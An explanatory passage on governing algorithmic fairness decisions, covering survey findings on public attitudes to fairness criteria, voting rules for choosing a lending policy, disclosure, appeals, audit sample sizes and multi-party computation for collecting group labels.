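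Across political and racial groups, participants approved of algorithms that gave equal treatment and condemned those that favoured the privileged. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated them as badly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the racial majority split in the same way. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions were unjust did not change their views of such algorithms.

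The descriptions didn't name any groups, and participants had different ideas about who was marginalised, if anyone. Lima and colleagues identify this as one source of the split, so the split is partly a disagreement about which groups count as marginalised. There was consensus on equal treatment, but its supporters might also divide if they had to choose between independence and separation, because an algorithm that is "equally likely" to recommend people from every group could satisfy either.

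A vote can produce a decision, but the voting method can determine the result. Suppose 100 people rank three lending policies.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | One threshold for all | Minimum true-positive rate | Equal selection rates |
| 40 | Equal selection rates | Minimum true-positive rate | One threshold for all |
| 15 | Minimum true-positive rate | Equal selection rates | One threshold for all |

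If only first choices count, one threshold wins with 45 votes. The food charity's method, called the Borda rule, gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. The minimum rate then wins with 115 points, ahead of equal selection rates with 95 and one threshold with 90.

Neither method protects a small minority. If 90 people had the first ranking and 10 the second, one threshold would win under both methods, although the 10 consider it the worst option. Wong discusses an alternative from the philosopher Gabriele Badano: choose the policy that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Here that would be the minimum rate, since nobody ranks it last. This rule suits decisions that could seriously harm a few people, but it gives those with extreme views an incentive to exaggerate their objections. Decision-makers therefore need to examine the reasons for an objection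 as well as its strength.

### Disclosure, appeals and reviews

Whoever chooses the policy will sometimes choose badly, so outsiders need a way to discover bad choices and change them. Disclosure is the easiest check. After ProPublica criticized COMPAS, Northpointe published its reasons for the fairness measure behind the tool, and Wong credits this with improving public understanding of the problem.

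But disclosure depends on the people who supply the information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studies a city's public register of algorithms with municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil-society groups. The official who commissions a system also gives the register's staff the information about it, so they could easily miss an omission.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that transparency and explanations of individual decisions promise to empower citizens but can leave them dependent on others. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with $2,000 more income. That could help her apply again, but she still couldn't tell whether the bank's model underestimates people like her.

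Appeals can correct mistakes about individuals, such as a default recorded under the wrong name, but they work less well against mistakes in the policy. In the loan example, 80 people in group B fail the test but would have repaid, and none of them can prove it. Appeals also favour people with time and money, as the property-tax appeals in Cook County suggest.

A periodic review can find patterns that no single applicant could see, but it needs enough cases. Suppose a screening model detects 80% of cancers in one group and 75% in another. The usual test of statistical significance would miss this difference more often than not with 400 cancers in each group, but would find it about nine times out of ten with 1,600. Small hospitals would have to pool their results to get enough cases.

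Reviewers also need group labels, even if the people making decisions never see them. One parent in Cheng's study wanted the child-welfare tool to use a family's race only to report disparities. Multi-party computation can make collecting these labels easier to accept. In a simplified version, every job applicant has a label of 1 if they belong to group B and 0 otherwise. Each applicant splits their label into two numbers that add up to it, such as 57 and −56 for a label of 1, and sends one to each of two organisations. Neither number alone reveals the label. Each organisation adds up the numbers it received from successful applicants, and the two totals together give the number of successful applicants from group B.

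Applicants still have to trust that the two organisations won't combine their records. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) describes a survey that asked 795 people in the EU which versions of this technique they would accept for checking hiring systems. The researchers recruited 300 more non-white participants because their first sample was mostly white. If members of a minority are less willing to share their data, an audit could miss the people it is meant to protect.
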